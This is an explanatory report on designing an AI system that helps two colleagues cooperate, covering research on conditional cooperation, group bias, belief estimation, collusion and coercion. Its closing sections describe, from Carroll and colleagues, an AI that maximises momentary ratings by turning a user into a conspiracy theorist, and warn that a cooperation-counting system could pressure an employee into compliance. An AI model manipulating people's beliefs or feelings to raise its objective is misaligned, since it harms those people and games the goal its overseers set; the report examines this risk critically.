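A conditional cooperator contributes if they expect others to contribute. Experimenters use the strategy method to separate this tendency from people's actual expectations. In the four-person public goods game described earlier, each participant states how much they would contribute for every average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 20 units. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 such experiments with more than 7,000 participants. Conditional cooperators were the largest group and free riders were common, but very few people contributed regardless of what others did. On average, 62 per cent were conditional cooperators, according to *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022).

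That paper also gives a reason to doubt that the 62 per cent all care about fairness. In its experiments, 845 people in Lausanne completed the task twice, once with human groupmates and once with computers that contributed at random and could not benefit. With humans, 76 per cent cooperated conditionally, and with computers 69 per cent did. People who care about fairness and understand the game should cooperate conditionally with humans and give the computers nothing, but only 7 per cent did this. Many of the others may have mistaken the game for a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the others. This would be the reverse of Omar's mistake. Or they may have applied habits of fairness to the computers. Either way, the strategy method doesn't isolate concern for other people.

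Whether someone counts as a conditional cooperator also depends on the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had 138 people play eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player responds to the first player's move. As second players, 13 per cent cooperated conditionally in all eight games, 13 per cent were free riders in all eight, and the other 74 per cent changed strategy at least once. People returned cooperation less often when they could gain more by exploiting it, and more often when exploiting it would hurt the other player more.

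A fixed disposition can produce this pattern. In one model that Gächter and colleagues discuss, people lose *β* units of satisfaction for each unit they earn above what the other player earns. Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and *S* the exploited cooperator's payoff. Exploiting is then worth *T* − *β*(*T* − *S*), so a person returns cooperation if *β* is above (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*). In one of the eight games, *T* was 600, *R* was 500 and *S* was 90, so the threshold was about 0.20. In another, *T* was 800, *R* was 500 and *S* was 180, so it was about 0.48. Someone with a *β* of 0.3 is a conditional cooperator in the first game and a free rider in the second.

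Gächter and colleagues therefore advise against applying such labels to games with different payoffs. Even within one game, the labels are only moderately stable. They cite an experiment by Muller and others (2008) in which 37 per cent of participants chose the same strategy in all five repetitions of a public goods game. Of those who had cooperated conditionally in an earlier repetition, 69 per cent did so again in the last.

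### Favouring one's own group

People cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) puts the average difference at 0.32 standard deviations. The difference was 0.19 in situations where group members don't depend on each other, such as the dictator game, and 0.42 in situations where they do, such as social dilemmas. If people meet insiders and outsiders equally often, 0.42 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, which is between the correlations of Honesty-Humility and social value orientation with cooperation in social dilemmas.

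These figures measure the average effect of pairing people within or across groups, not how much each person favours their own group. A system that knows who belongs to which group can therefore use them without labelling anyone as biased. Favouritism was stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did, and stronger when they chose simultaneously than when one went first. So if Ruth and Omar came from rival departments, it might help for one of them to write a first page before the other had to commit any time.

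Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also found that people give extra help to insiders but do not set out to harm outsiders. According to *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, researchers do not know how much of this favouritism comes from caring more about insiders and how much from expecting better behaviour from them. A system could correct a mistaken expectation with evidence about how outsiders behave, but the evidence would have little effect on someone who simply cares less about them.

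### Dispositions compared with judgements of the situation

Social value orientation has a correlation of 0.28 with cooperation in social dilemmas, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance. Honesty-Humility accounts for about 3 per cent and general trust for about 2. In the lottery-ticket experiment by Gerpott and colleagues, people's perceptions of the game accounted for 32 per cent. According to Columbus and Molho, perceptions explain about 25 to 50 per cent of the variance in behaviour between games across several studies. But that range is about why people cooperate more in one game than in another, and personality could hardly explain that if similar people play both.

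The advantage is less clear in daily life. The correlation between perceived conflict and behaviour was 0.28 when the same person reported both, and 0.13 when a partner reported the behaviour. The correlations for social value orientation are about as strong as the first figure and stronger than the second, though they come from laboratory games.

Comparing the two kinds of variable in the same people is fairer. *Situational Affordances for Prosocial Behaviour* (Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet, 2019) did this for Honesty-Humility in a series of paid games and two large studies of daily life. It found only inconsistent evidence that the trait was linked to prosocial behaviour, whereas perceptions of conflict and power were linked to prosocial behaviour in both the laboratory and daily life.

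A system cannot work out these perceptions from personality either. Columbus and Molho report that broad personality traits correlate below 0.20 with how much dependence and conflict people see in everyday situations, and have no clear link with how much power they see. People's perceptions are still more stable than these correlations suggest, so Omar may have a lasting tendency to see conflict that standard personality tests don't detect. His earlier answers would be a better guide to that tendency than his personality scores.

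Personality should, in theory, matter more when people's interests conflict. Suppose Omar is certain that Ruth will work on the proposal. In the Stag Hunt, he does best by joining her, even if he gives her payoff no weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joining brings each of them 3, while staying away brings him 5 and her 0. If *w* is the weight he gives her payoff relative to his own, he will join only if 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, so *w* must be more than two-thirds.

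The evidence is mixed on whether the degree of conflict in a situation changes how well traits predict cooperation. Thielmann and colleagues found that traits involving concern for others, including social value orientation and Honesty-Humility, predicted cooperation better in games with more conflict. Selfish traits such as Machiavellianism predicted uncooperative behaviour best where conflict was low. But Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet found that the effect of Honesty-Humility did not depend on conflict or power, whether these were measured by actual payoffs or by people's perceptions.

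Neither result is decisive. The meta-analysis accounts for group size, repetition and payment, but it compares games from different experiments, which may differ in other ways. The second project tested only one trait, whose effect was so inconsistent that conflict had little to strengthen. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (Popov and Thielmann, 2024) still calls for more research on how situations bring out particular traits. A system should not rely on personality tests becoming more accurate when a dispute is serious.

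### A rule for choosing what to model

A variable belongs in the model only if it predicts cooperation, the system can estimate it from the little data that two colleagues provide, and different values would lead the system to act differently. If the system would give Omar the same message whatever his Honesty-Humility score, the score is useless. For a variable that meets all three conditions, the designer should then weigh its benefit against the harm that a wrong or leaked estimate would cause.

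Even a weakly predictive label can do harm. Suppose Ruth will join a proposal only if she thinks there is at least a 75 per cent chance that Omar will work on it, and she puts that chance at 80 per cent. Then she sees a leaked label that describes him as less cooperative than average. Suppose the system gives this label to 59 per cent of people who will hold back and 41 per cent of people who will contribute, which is roughly the accuracy that a correlation of 0.28 allows. If she weighs this evidence correctly, her estimate falls to about 74 per cent, so she stays away even though Omar would probably have contributed.

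| Candidate | Does it predict cooperation? | Can the system estimate it with little data? | Can the system act on it? | Harm from a wrong or leaked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | Modestly: 0.28 in social dilemmas | Yes, if people agree to take a short test | Sometimes, by changing the payoffs for people who would otherwise hold back | High: it marks someone as selfish |
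| Honesty-Humility | Weakly: 0.18 | By questionnaire, but people have reason to flatter themselves at work | Rarely | High: it sounds like a verdict on their honesty |
| General trust | Weakly: 0.15 | Yes, with a few questions | Yes, by offering assurance or a small first step | Moderate: others may avoid a distrustful person or exploit a trusting one |
| Conditional cooperation | Within one game, but labels change with the payoffs | Poorly: it takes many choices, and confusion affects the answers | Yes, by showing that others contribute | High: colleagues may stop contributing alongside a "free rider" |
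| Favouring one's own group | Modestly: 0.42 standard deviations in situations with interdependence | Membership often, individual bias hardly ever | Yes, through pairings and the order of moves | High: it may reveal a sensitive membership or suggest prejudice |

None of the five does well on every criterion. Honesty-Humility is the easiest to reject, because it predicts little and gives the system almost nothing to act on. General trust and group membership are more useful, but the system can often skip them and ask directly whether Omar expects Ruth to contribute.

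### Expectations and situations before character

By the same rule, the system should first model what a person expects of a partner and how they view the task. A person's expectations determine their best choice in a Stag Hunt, and the system can ask about them directly and offer evidence if they are mistaken. Getting an expectation wrong also does less lasting damage than getting a trait wrong. If the system wrongly infers that Omar doubts Ruth is free this afternoon, the mistake stops mattering tomorrow, but a mistaken judgment that he is selfish may carry over to his next team. The law also limits some inferences about people's traits.

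One serious objection to this order is that people's expectations are partly a product of their character. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues report in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that social value orientation predicts how much cooperation people expect from others. Someone whose doubts come from a general outlook may accept the evidence about Ruth and still doubt the next colleague.

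Character can also affect behaviour without changing expectations. Columbus (2021), in *Honesty-humility, beliefs, and prosocial behaviour*, studied stockpiling during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that beliefs about what others would do did not explain the effect of Honesty-Humility. People who scored high on the trait may have been more willing to give up a personal benefit. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, accurate expectations give a selfish person no reason to contribute.

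These objections matter most when interests really conflict or when the system has to pair people who have never met. In those cases, the system could invite people to take a short test of social value orientation, keep the scores private and discard them after the task. But when interests conflict, it can often change how the work is arranged instead, for example by recording who wrote each page, which helps whatever the colleagues are like.

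A planner can also use findings about people in general, without classifying individuals. If 62 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, the chance that all four members of a random group are conditional cooperators is only about 15 per cent. Rules for shared work should therefore still work when at least one member does not reciprocate.

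## Estimating what a person thinks and expects

Omar has twice declined to work on a joint document, and the reason is unclear. He may believe that his interests conflict with Ruth's, or he may know that they both want the proposal but doubt that she will do her part. These explanations call for different help, so the system has to estimate which is more likely. It can study his choices, ask him, interpret his behaviour or his words, or analyse the task.

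### Two refusals and one question

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose people who see a conflict contribute 10 per cent of the time, people who doubt their colleague contribute 40 per cent of the time, and the system starts with even odds between the two explanations. A refusal is 90 per cent likely if Omar sees a conflict and 60 per cent likely if he doubts Ruth. By Bayes' rule, each refusal multiplies the odds that he sees a conflict by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After two refusals, the odds are 2.25 to 1 that he sees a conflict.

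The system then asks whether he agrees with the item "We can both obtain our preferred outcomes" from the Situational Interdependence Scale. Suppose 20 per cent of people who see a conflict would say yes, compared with 80 per cent of people who only doubt the other person. A "yes" then divides the odds that he sees a conflict by four.

| Evidence | Sees conflict | Doubts the other |
|---|---|---|
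| None | 50% | 50% |
| One refusal | 60% | 40% |
| Two refusals | 69% | 31% |
| Two refusals, then "yes" | 36% | 64% |
| Two refusals, then "no" | 90% | 10% |

One "yes" outweighs two refusals because refusals are common under both explanations. Omar would have to refuse four times to outweigh it. A contribution would be as informative as the "yes", since it is four times as likely if Omar only doubts Ruth, but the system might have to wait weeks for one.

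The calculation also assumes that the system has considered every plausible explanation. Omar may have been busy. Suppose busy people refuse 95 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of them would say "yes" to the question. If all three explanations start out equally likely, then after two refusals and a "yes", the chance that he was busy is 62 per cent and the chance that he doubts Ruth is only 25 per cent. A system that left out this explanation would try to reassure Omar about Ruth when he more likely needs a free afternoon.

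### What to ask, and whether to believe the answer

The scale's short version, which Columbus and Molho reproduce, has two items for each dimension, worded in opposite directions, so someone who agrees with everything gets a middling score instead of a high one.

The item about preferred outcomes suits Omar's case well, because both colleagues can get their best outcome in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma he imagines. But the scale has no item about whether he expects Ruth to turn up, so the system has to ask him separately and compare his answer with the 75 per cent threshold.

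People may not answer honestly if they expect their manager to see their answers. Suppose half of those who would privately say "no" say "yes" to look cooperative. The chance of a "yes" then rises from 20 to 60 per cent among people who see a conflict, and from 80 to 90 per cent among people who doubt the other. After Omar's two refusals, a "yes" would still leave a 60 per cent chance that he sees a conflict, so the system would favour that explanation even though his answer seems to rule it out. Keeping answers from the manager would protect Omar and make the answers more informative.

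### Faces, bodies and voices

A system that could read these judgements from behaviour would not need to interrupt anyone. Dudzik, Columbus and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing Perceived Interdependence in Face-to-Face Negotiations*, tested this with recordings of 106 pairs negotiating a job contract. One person played the applicant and the other the HR manager. They had to agree on eight issues, such as salary and annual bonus, and the points they earned were worth real money.

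In the low-conflict version, both people wanted the same option on five issues and opposite options on one. In the high-conflict version, they wanted the same option on one issue and opposite options on five. In both versions, they could gain by trading concessions on the other two issues. The researchers also varied power in some pairs by raising or lowering what one negotiator would earn if the pair reached no agreement. The pairs talked for three five-minute periods, and everyone completed the ten-item version of the scale before the first period and after each period.

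Software then measured facial movements, gaze, head position, the positions of the neck, shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 65 properties of the voice. An algorithm called MINIROCKET converted these measurements into thousands of numbers, each recording how often a particular temporal pattern occurred. Two classifiers used the numbers to predict whether a person's rating on each dimension was high or low-to-medium. One was a ridge classifier, which adds up weighted evidence, and the other was a support vector machine, which can also use combinations of patterns. Dudzik and colleagues tested both classifiers only on pairs left out of training.

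They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on high ratings and on the rest. Always guessing the more common answer scores 0.5. These are the better of the two classifiers' scores wherever at least one reliably beat that:

| What the person perceived | From their own behaviour | From their partner's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interests | 0.568 | 0.552 |
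| Relative power | 0.568 | Not above chance |
| Future interdependence | 0.521 | Not above chance |
| Information certainty | Not above chance | 0.538 |
| Mutual dependence | Not above chance | Not above chance |

Only the support vector machine recognised future interdependence, and only from a person's own behaviour. Dudzik and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their discussion that the partner's behaviour also helps to predict future interdependence.

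Even 0.568 has little practical use. Suppose a classifier is right 56.8 per cent of the time both about people who see a conflict and about people who don't. If it judged that Omar sees little conflict after his two refusals, the chance that he sees one would fall only from 69 to 63 per cent. The system would need about five independent readings to give as much evidence as one "yes" answer, and five video clips of the same man at the same desk are not independent. The negotiators answered ten questions four times during a short conversation, so asking is not much of a burden.

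Better data might raise the scores. Participants rated mutual dependence as high in 561 of the 632 recorded periods, which left few examples of lower levels. The camera also missed many arm movements, and the researchers had to fill in elbow positions in about 86 per cent of frames. This could matter because crossed arms were the cue that made people see more conflict in the drawings that Gerpott and colleagues used.

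Members of the same group have since studied how people choose whom to work with. *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) connects first impressions with later cooperation, and *PARSEL*, by Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, provides a dataset for modelling partner choice.

The same behaviour can also mean different things. *Interactive Communication* (2025), a review, reports that nonverbal signals vary so much between people and contexts that researchers struggle to define a normal baseline. It also reports that people whose movements or gaze are synchronised tend to feel more rapport. Yet *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale* found, in 16 groups of four, that people reported less rapport with each other when their vocal pitch was synchronised, and that the link depended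 on the rater's openness to experience. A system that treated synchrony as a sign of rapport could therefore misjudge both the person and the situation. EU law also bans most emotion recognition at work, which may rule out this approach in Omar's office.

### Messages and conversations

Language models recognise some emotions well from what people write or say. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with human raters on 450 remarks. Agreement averaged 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.80 for anger, which psychologists have linked to perceived conflict. But the raters were observers too, so the model's agreement with them doesn't establish what the speakers felt.

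*The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested something closer to what a cooperation system needs. Two native speakers independently annotated each of 100 scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films. They judged whether the characters' goals aligned, who had more power, and how the characters themselves saw both. The table gives the agreement between the two annotators, and between annotators and two language models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The French figure comes first.

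| Judgement | Two people | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the speakers' goals align | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| How a character sees that alignment | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.17 |
| Who has more power | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.12 |

The models came close to human agreement on whether goals aligned, at least in French. They did much worse at judging how the characters themselves saw this, which is what the system needs to know about Omar. Even people found power difficult to judge. Newer models may do better, but offices are harder in one respect, because colleagues leave out whatever they both already know, while screenwriters make sure the audience can follow a scene.

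Some of the models' errors were cultural. In the Egyptian scenes, they inferred a character's religion from common expressions such as "Inshallah", while human annotators often gave no answer because they lacked evidence. In both languages, the models tended to label coercion as legitimate authority. If Omar's manager pressed him to work unpaid evenings, such a model might describe this as normal authority. The human annotators also disagreed about whether behavior was coercion or legitimate authority, especially in a film about an abusive father.

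Culture may affect people themselves as well as the model that interprets them. Columbus and Molho leave open whether culture shapes how people see particular situations or everyday situations shape culture. Dudzik and colleagues' recordings can't be used to answer this question, since 182 of their 212 participants were born in the Netherlands. When a system's estimates fail in a new country, the designer therefore can't assume that better translation will fix them.

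The choice of model can matter too. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked 21 language models to judge people who had helped others or refused to. The models largely agreed when the potential recipient had a good reputation, but their judgements varied when the recipient had a bad one. If Omar refused to help a notorious free rider, one model might record him as uncooperative and another might not.

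Even sincere statements may give the system little new information. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people exchanged messages with an AI partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated 94.4 per cent of the time after writing a message and 95.2 per cent of the time after writing one that contained a promise. A promise can't improve predictions much when nearly everyone cooperates. It might be more informative in a group where only half the members do.

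### Working it out from the task

All these methods estimate what Omar thinks, but the system has to analyse the task to establish whether he is right. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) offers a way to separate facts from beliefs. By its definition, Ruth objectively depends on Omar if she can't complete a task without him and he can supply what she lacks. A dependence network records these facts, what each person believes about them, and what each believes the other believes.

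For the proposal, the network would record that Ruth can't produce anything useful alone, that Omar thinks she can, and that Ruth suspects he thinks so. Under the definition, if Omar doesn't realise that Ruth depends on him, he must be overestimating what she can do alone, underestimating what he can add, or both. The system can ask about each possibility.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also use the network to calculate a person's negotiating power. Suppose Ruth needs a budget, which Omar would get right 90 per cent of the time, and he needs an analysis, which she would get right 80 per cent of the time. If nobody else wants his help, he adds 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, to her negotiating power. If two other colleagues want his help, the formula divides this by three, giving 0.24. But an exchange can begin only if both know what they could do for each other.

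People have another motive to answer strategically here, because bargaining depends on these beliefs. To get a lighter share of the work, Omar might say he doesn't need the analysis. A system can guard against this only if it has reliable information about the task to check his answer against. Falcone and Castelfranchi present a formal theory without an experiment, and they don't explain how to obtain measures of ability such as the 90 per cent above.

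Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, did test their approach on people. They adapted a trust index that the psychologist John Gottman developed in research on couples. The index is 1/2 + *a*/(2*b*), where, as before, *a* is the average effect of a person's own choice on their payoff and *b* is the average effect of the other's choice on it. The index applies only if well-placed trust brings the person's best outcome and misplaced trust brings the worst.

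In Razin and Feigh's example, a driver decides whether to use a car's self-driving mode. A driver who trusts the mode gets 50 if it works and −100 if it fails. A driver who drives manually gets −50 if the self-driving mode would have worked, because of regret, and 30 if it would have failed. Trusting lowers the average payoff by 15 and a reliable car raises it by 35, so the index is 0.5 − 15/(2 × 35), or about 0.29. Razin and Feigh describe trust as freely given when the index is above 0.5 and as forced or coerced when it is below. Forced or coerced trust includes cases where an incentive overcomes the person's reluctance.

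The same formula gives 0.25 for Ruth and Omar's Stag Hunt, which is just one minus the 75 per cent threshold and so adds nothing new. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives about 0.29, which would wrongly suggest that the case for trust is stronger there than in the Stag Hunt, even though a player always does better by not contributing. The conditions for using the index exclude the Prisoner's Dilemma, because trusting a contributor does not give a player the best outcome in that game. These conditions are more useful than the index for telling Omar's two games apart.

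Razin and Feigh first analysed choices by 116 students, keeping the 106 of 240 games that met the conditions. Models based on interdependence predicted trust better than models based on fairness or narrow self-interest. The index was among the most important variables, along with how much the other player stood to gain from being trustworthy.

They then gave 60 people written scenarios with payoff tables, such as letting a stranger watch their luggage or following a robot's directions during a fire. In these scenarios, the most important variable was the gain from coordination, which the index leaves out. A model using that variable, the other party's incentives and the index classified about 70 per cent of decisions correctly. A more complex model reached 100 per cent on the data used to fit it, but the models had considerably higher error rates on new decisions.

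Most participants said they relied more on the payoff table than on the story. Omar has no such table, so a system that calculates the index for him must first guess his payoffs, including feelings such as regret. A few facts about the task are easier to establish than these payoffs.

### When people think a system has predicted them

People may also change their choices because they believe that a system has already predicted them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants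 chose, so taking both boxes always paid one dollar more than taking only Box B.

In the largest study, 42 to 45 per cent left the dollar behind when they believed that an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15 per cent when they believed that a random device had filled the box. Across the first two studies, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of this choice by 3.39, although no AI had predicted anything. Belief in the system's accuracy cannot fully explain the choice, because people who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of that accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that those who took one box treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted.

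In a similar experiment by Shafir and Tversky in 1992, 65 per cent of people took one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that the stakes, around a dollar, were too small to show that people cared mainly about money. Naito and Shirado's stakes were small too, but their comparison group faced the same amounts, so small stakes alone can't explain the difference. Predictions by human experts also had this effect. In imagined situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 11 per cent of the time with no prediction, 27 per cent after an AI prediction and 37 per cent after a human expert's.

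In another study, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the rest it always predicted one. Its overall accuracy still rose from 51 to 59 per cent, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could also explain much of the rise, because people in the first group found Box B empty whenever they took only that box. More surprisingly, 31 per cent of that group still took only Box B in the last round.

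These games had no other player, so they can't show how a forecast would affect cooperation. But if a forecast does change people's choices, it could distort the system's estimate of Omar. Suppose people who only doubt their colleague refuse 60 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent after seeing a forecast that they will refuse. Omar's refusal would then be equally likely under both explanations, so the system couldn't use it to tell which is true. The forecast would also seem correct. The system should therefore ask for his view before showing him any forecast, and record which choices he made after seeing one.

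## Deciding whether to step in and choosing an action

After Omar refuses twice and answers "yes" to its question, the system estimates a 64 per cent chance that he merely doubts Ruth. It could now explain the payoffs to him, tell him what Ruth intends, or leave him alone. The best choice depends on the system's goal, and more cooperation isn't always better.

### When more cooperation does harm

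People can cooperate at the expense of others outside the group, as when firms agree on prices or students share answers in an exam. Dafoe and colleagues note that productive societies forbid both, because competition can reward effort and reveal information.

Software can help people collude without giving anyone an order. The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. Landlords can ignore the recommendations, Fortune (2025) reports, but critics said the software drew on a mass of confidential data and helped its clients charge as much as possible. The US government's chief antitrust lawyer accused the company of "replacing competition with coordination". RealPage settled the U.S. Department of Justice's case without admitting wrongdoing, and the proposed terms included a court-appointed monitor. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large owners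 and operators, and a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in their case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny the allegations, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

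If the allegations were true, each landlord who kept rents high increased the others' profits. A system that considered only the landlords' payoffs would treat this as a Prisoner's Dilemma and try to help them cooperate. Cooperation can also harm outsiders on a smaller scale. A joint proposal raises Ruth and Omar's combined payoff from 6 to 8, but if it takes money from a third colleague's project and lowers her payoff by more than 2, the three colleagues' combined payoff falls. The designer should ask whom the cooperation harms outside the group, and whether the rivalry it replaces was useful.

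Other members of a group can also exploit a generous one. In the public goods game described earlier, a person who gives all 20 units while the other three give nothing ends with 8, and the others with 28 each. The group's total still rises from 80 to 92, so a system that aims to raise the total would urge the giver to keep giving.

A language model that judges people's conduct could add to the pressure to help a free rider by condemning people who refuse. In the simulations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, the models' disagreements about how to treat people with bad reputations affected how common cooperation became. Payoffs alone can't settle what is fair, because two parties who know all the payoffs may still disagree about whether they are cooperating fairly or one is exploiting the other (Baumann, 2022, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*). The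 designer should find out whether the same person keeps bearing the cost, and whether that person would continue if they knew how little the others gave.

A less powerful person may go along with a request only because refusing would leave them worse off. Suppose Omar's payoff falls by 2 if he works an unpaid evening, while his manager's rises by 1, and Omar expects to lose 3 if he refuses. He complies, and their combined payoff falls by 1. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from someone through threats or force, and note that it need not benefit the parties overall, whereas cooperation does.

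A penalty for refusing is not always coercive. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a contract, in which each party accepts a penalty for breaking it so that the other can rely on them. Omar, by contrast, never agreed to a penalty for keeping his evenings free. The designer should ask what happens to a person who refuses, who chose that consequence, and whether the person would still agree if there were no penalty for refusing.

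Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Omar has little reason to be reassured by this argument if only his manager has the system.

### Who may set the goal

As the system's operator, the manager has some claim to set the goal, because the manager pays for the system, is responsible for the work, and may notice problems for other teams that Ruth and Omar overlook. But the manager also benefits when Omar works evenings without pay.

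Ruth and Omar are better judges of how burdensome the work is for them, but a system that served only one of them might try to get as much as possible out of the other. Baumann notes that a cooperation problem, seen from one individual's perspective, can become the problem of how to exploit an opponent. A group vote doesn't protect everyone either. In the public goods game, three free riders get 28 each instead of 20 if the fourth person keeps giving, so they would outvote the giver three to one.

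Baumann proposes a modest goal for artificial agents that learn to deal with each other. They should reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, which is one that can't be improved for one agent without making it worse for another. This goal rules out both players refusing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gets 1 when both could get 3. It still allows exploitation, because when one player gets 5 and the other 0, any change that helps the second hurts the first.

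A safer arrangement lets the operator propose a goal but lets each participant refuse without penalty. The system also may not leave anyone worse off than they would have been without it. The operator or the law needs to protect people outside the group, since they have no chance to refuse.

Even one person's wishes may not provide a stable goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and even less clear if the assistant helped to change her mind.

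### Matching the action to the cause

Baumann distinguishes two reasons for refusing to cooperate. Greed is the hope of getting more than mutual cooperation would bring, and fear is the worry that the other person won't cooperate. The Stag Hunt involves only fear, Chicken involves only greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma involves both.

Assurance can remove fear, but greed requires a different remedy, such as a conditional commitment. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of information from failures of commitment, in which people can't make credible promises. Suppose Ruth can bind herself to contribute if and only if Omar does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he then gets 3 for contributing and 1 for holding back, so he contributes. If she binds herself unconditionally, for example by finishing her half first, he gets 3 for contributing and 5 for holding back, so he exploits her.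 In the Stag Hunt, an unconditional commitment is enough, because he then gets 4 for contributing and 3 for holding back.

| What the system finds | What may help | Risk if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People imagine a conflict | Explain the payoffs in a form they can check | If the conflict is real, someone may contribute at a loss |
| Their interests really conflict | Change the payoffs or shares, or arrange conditional commitments | New rules may suggest that colleagues can't trust each other |
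| They doubt each other | Pass on true intentions, or let one person commit first | Someone who sees a conflict may be more tempted to hold back |
| One person has much more power | Guarantee that refusing is safe, or give the weaker person a private say | The group gains an extra step that it didn't need |
| They hardly depend on each other | Probably leave them alone | They may miss a chance to work together |

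The table is inferred from the games and from research on how people judge situations, and the evidence for it is uneven. Experiments support the first row, since changing how much conflict people perceived changed how much they cooperated. The last row rests mainly on the small positive link between mutual dependence and cooperation in daily life, so leaving people alone is a cautious default rather than an established remedy.

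Several rows may apply at once, and the system should check for unequal power first. If Omar is afraid of his manager, he may hide both a conflict and a doubt, and the system's other findings will be unreliable.

The actions also differ in how long they have to last. In Baumann's simulations, a planner rewarded and punished learning programs to make them cooperate. In some games the programs kept cooperating after the planner stopped, but in others they needed continued intervention. This may be because nobody gains by abandoning mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gains by defecting once the incentives end.

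### The decision as a model

A partially observable Markov decision process is a standard way to model a series of choices when part of the situation is hidden. For Ruth and Omar, it has these parts:

| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state | *s* | Pages written and time left |
| Hidden human state | *z* | What Omar believes about the payoffs, what he expects of Ruth and what he thinks the system is for |
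| Action | *a* | Ask, explain, relay an intention or do nothing |
| Observation | *o* | Omar's answer, or whether he contributes |
| Model of change | *T* | How likely an explanation is to change Omar's view |
| Objective | *U* | How good the result is, and for whom |

The system can't see *z*, so it keeps a probability *b*(*z*) for each possibility. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates these probabilities in two steps. It first works out how the action may have changed Omar, and then how well each possible state explains what he did:

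*b*′(*z*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *z*′, *a*) × Σ *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) *b*(*z*)

The sum runs over all the states Omar might have been in before. If the action doesn't change him, this is the same Bayesian update the system used for his refusals and his answer. The system then chooses the plan with the highest expected total of *U*. That plan may begin with a question, which produces no work on the proposal but can improve the system's next choice.

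Researchers have extended this basic model to allow for deeper changes in people. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) adds a second hidden variable for how a person's responses change over repeated encounters. For instance, if the system keeps reminding Omar about proposals, he may learn to ignore it. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, the AI system's actions can change a person's preferences, beliefs or emotions, and with them the standard the person uses to judge the result. The system then needs a rule for whether the person's judgement before or after the change counts.

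### Why the cooperation rate is a dangerous objective

Suppose the designer sets *U* to 1 whenever somebody contributes and 0 otherwise. The system then has no reason to distinguish willing contributors from exploited or frightened ones. It can also increase *U* by changing people so that they contribute more readily, whether or not the change is good for them.

Carroll and colleagues show how this incentive arises even when a system is designed to satisfy people. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and scores them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. Over three steps, his scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment over three or more steps, its best plan is always to convert him. A system that counts Omar's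 contributions could likewise raise its count by making him anxious about saying no.

Judging everything by the person's initial views avoids this but preserves their mistakes. If Omar starts out believing that half a proposal earns credit, a system that adopts his initial view has no reason to correct him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so restrictive that the system could do nothing in many settings. They doubt that a definitive answer exists, but note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one. Correcting Omar about a fact he can check himself is one of the easier cases, because he probably wanted to know the truth beforehand and will be glad to know it afterwards.

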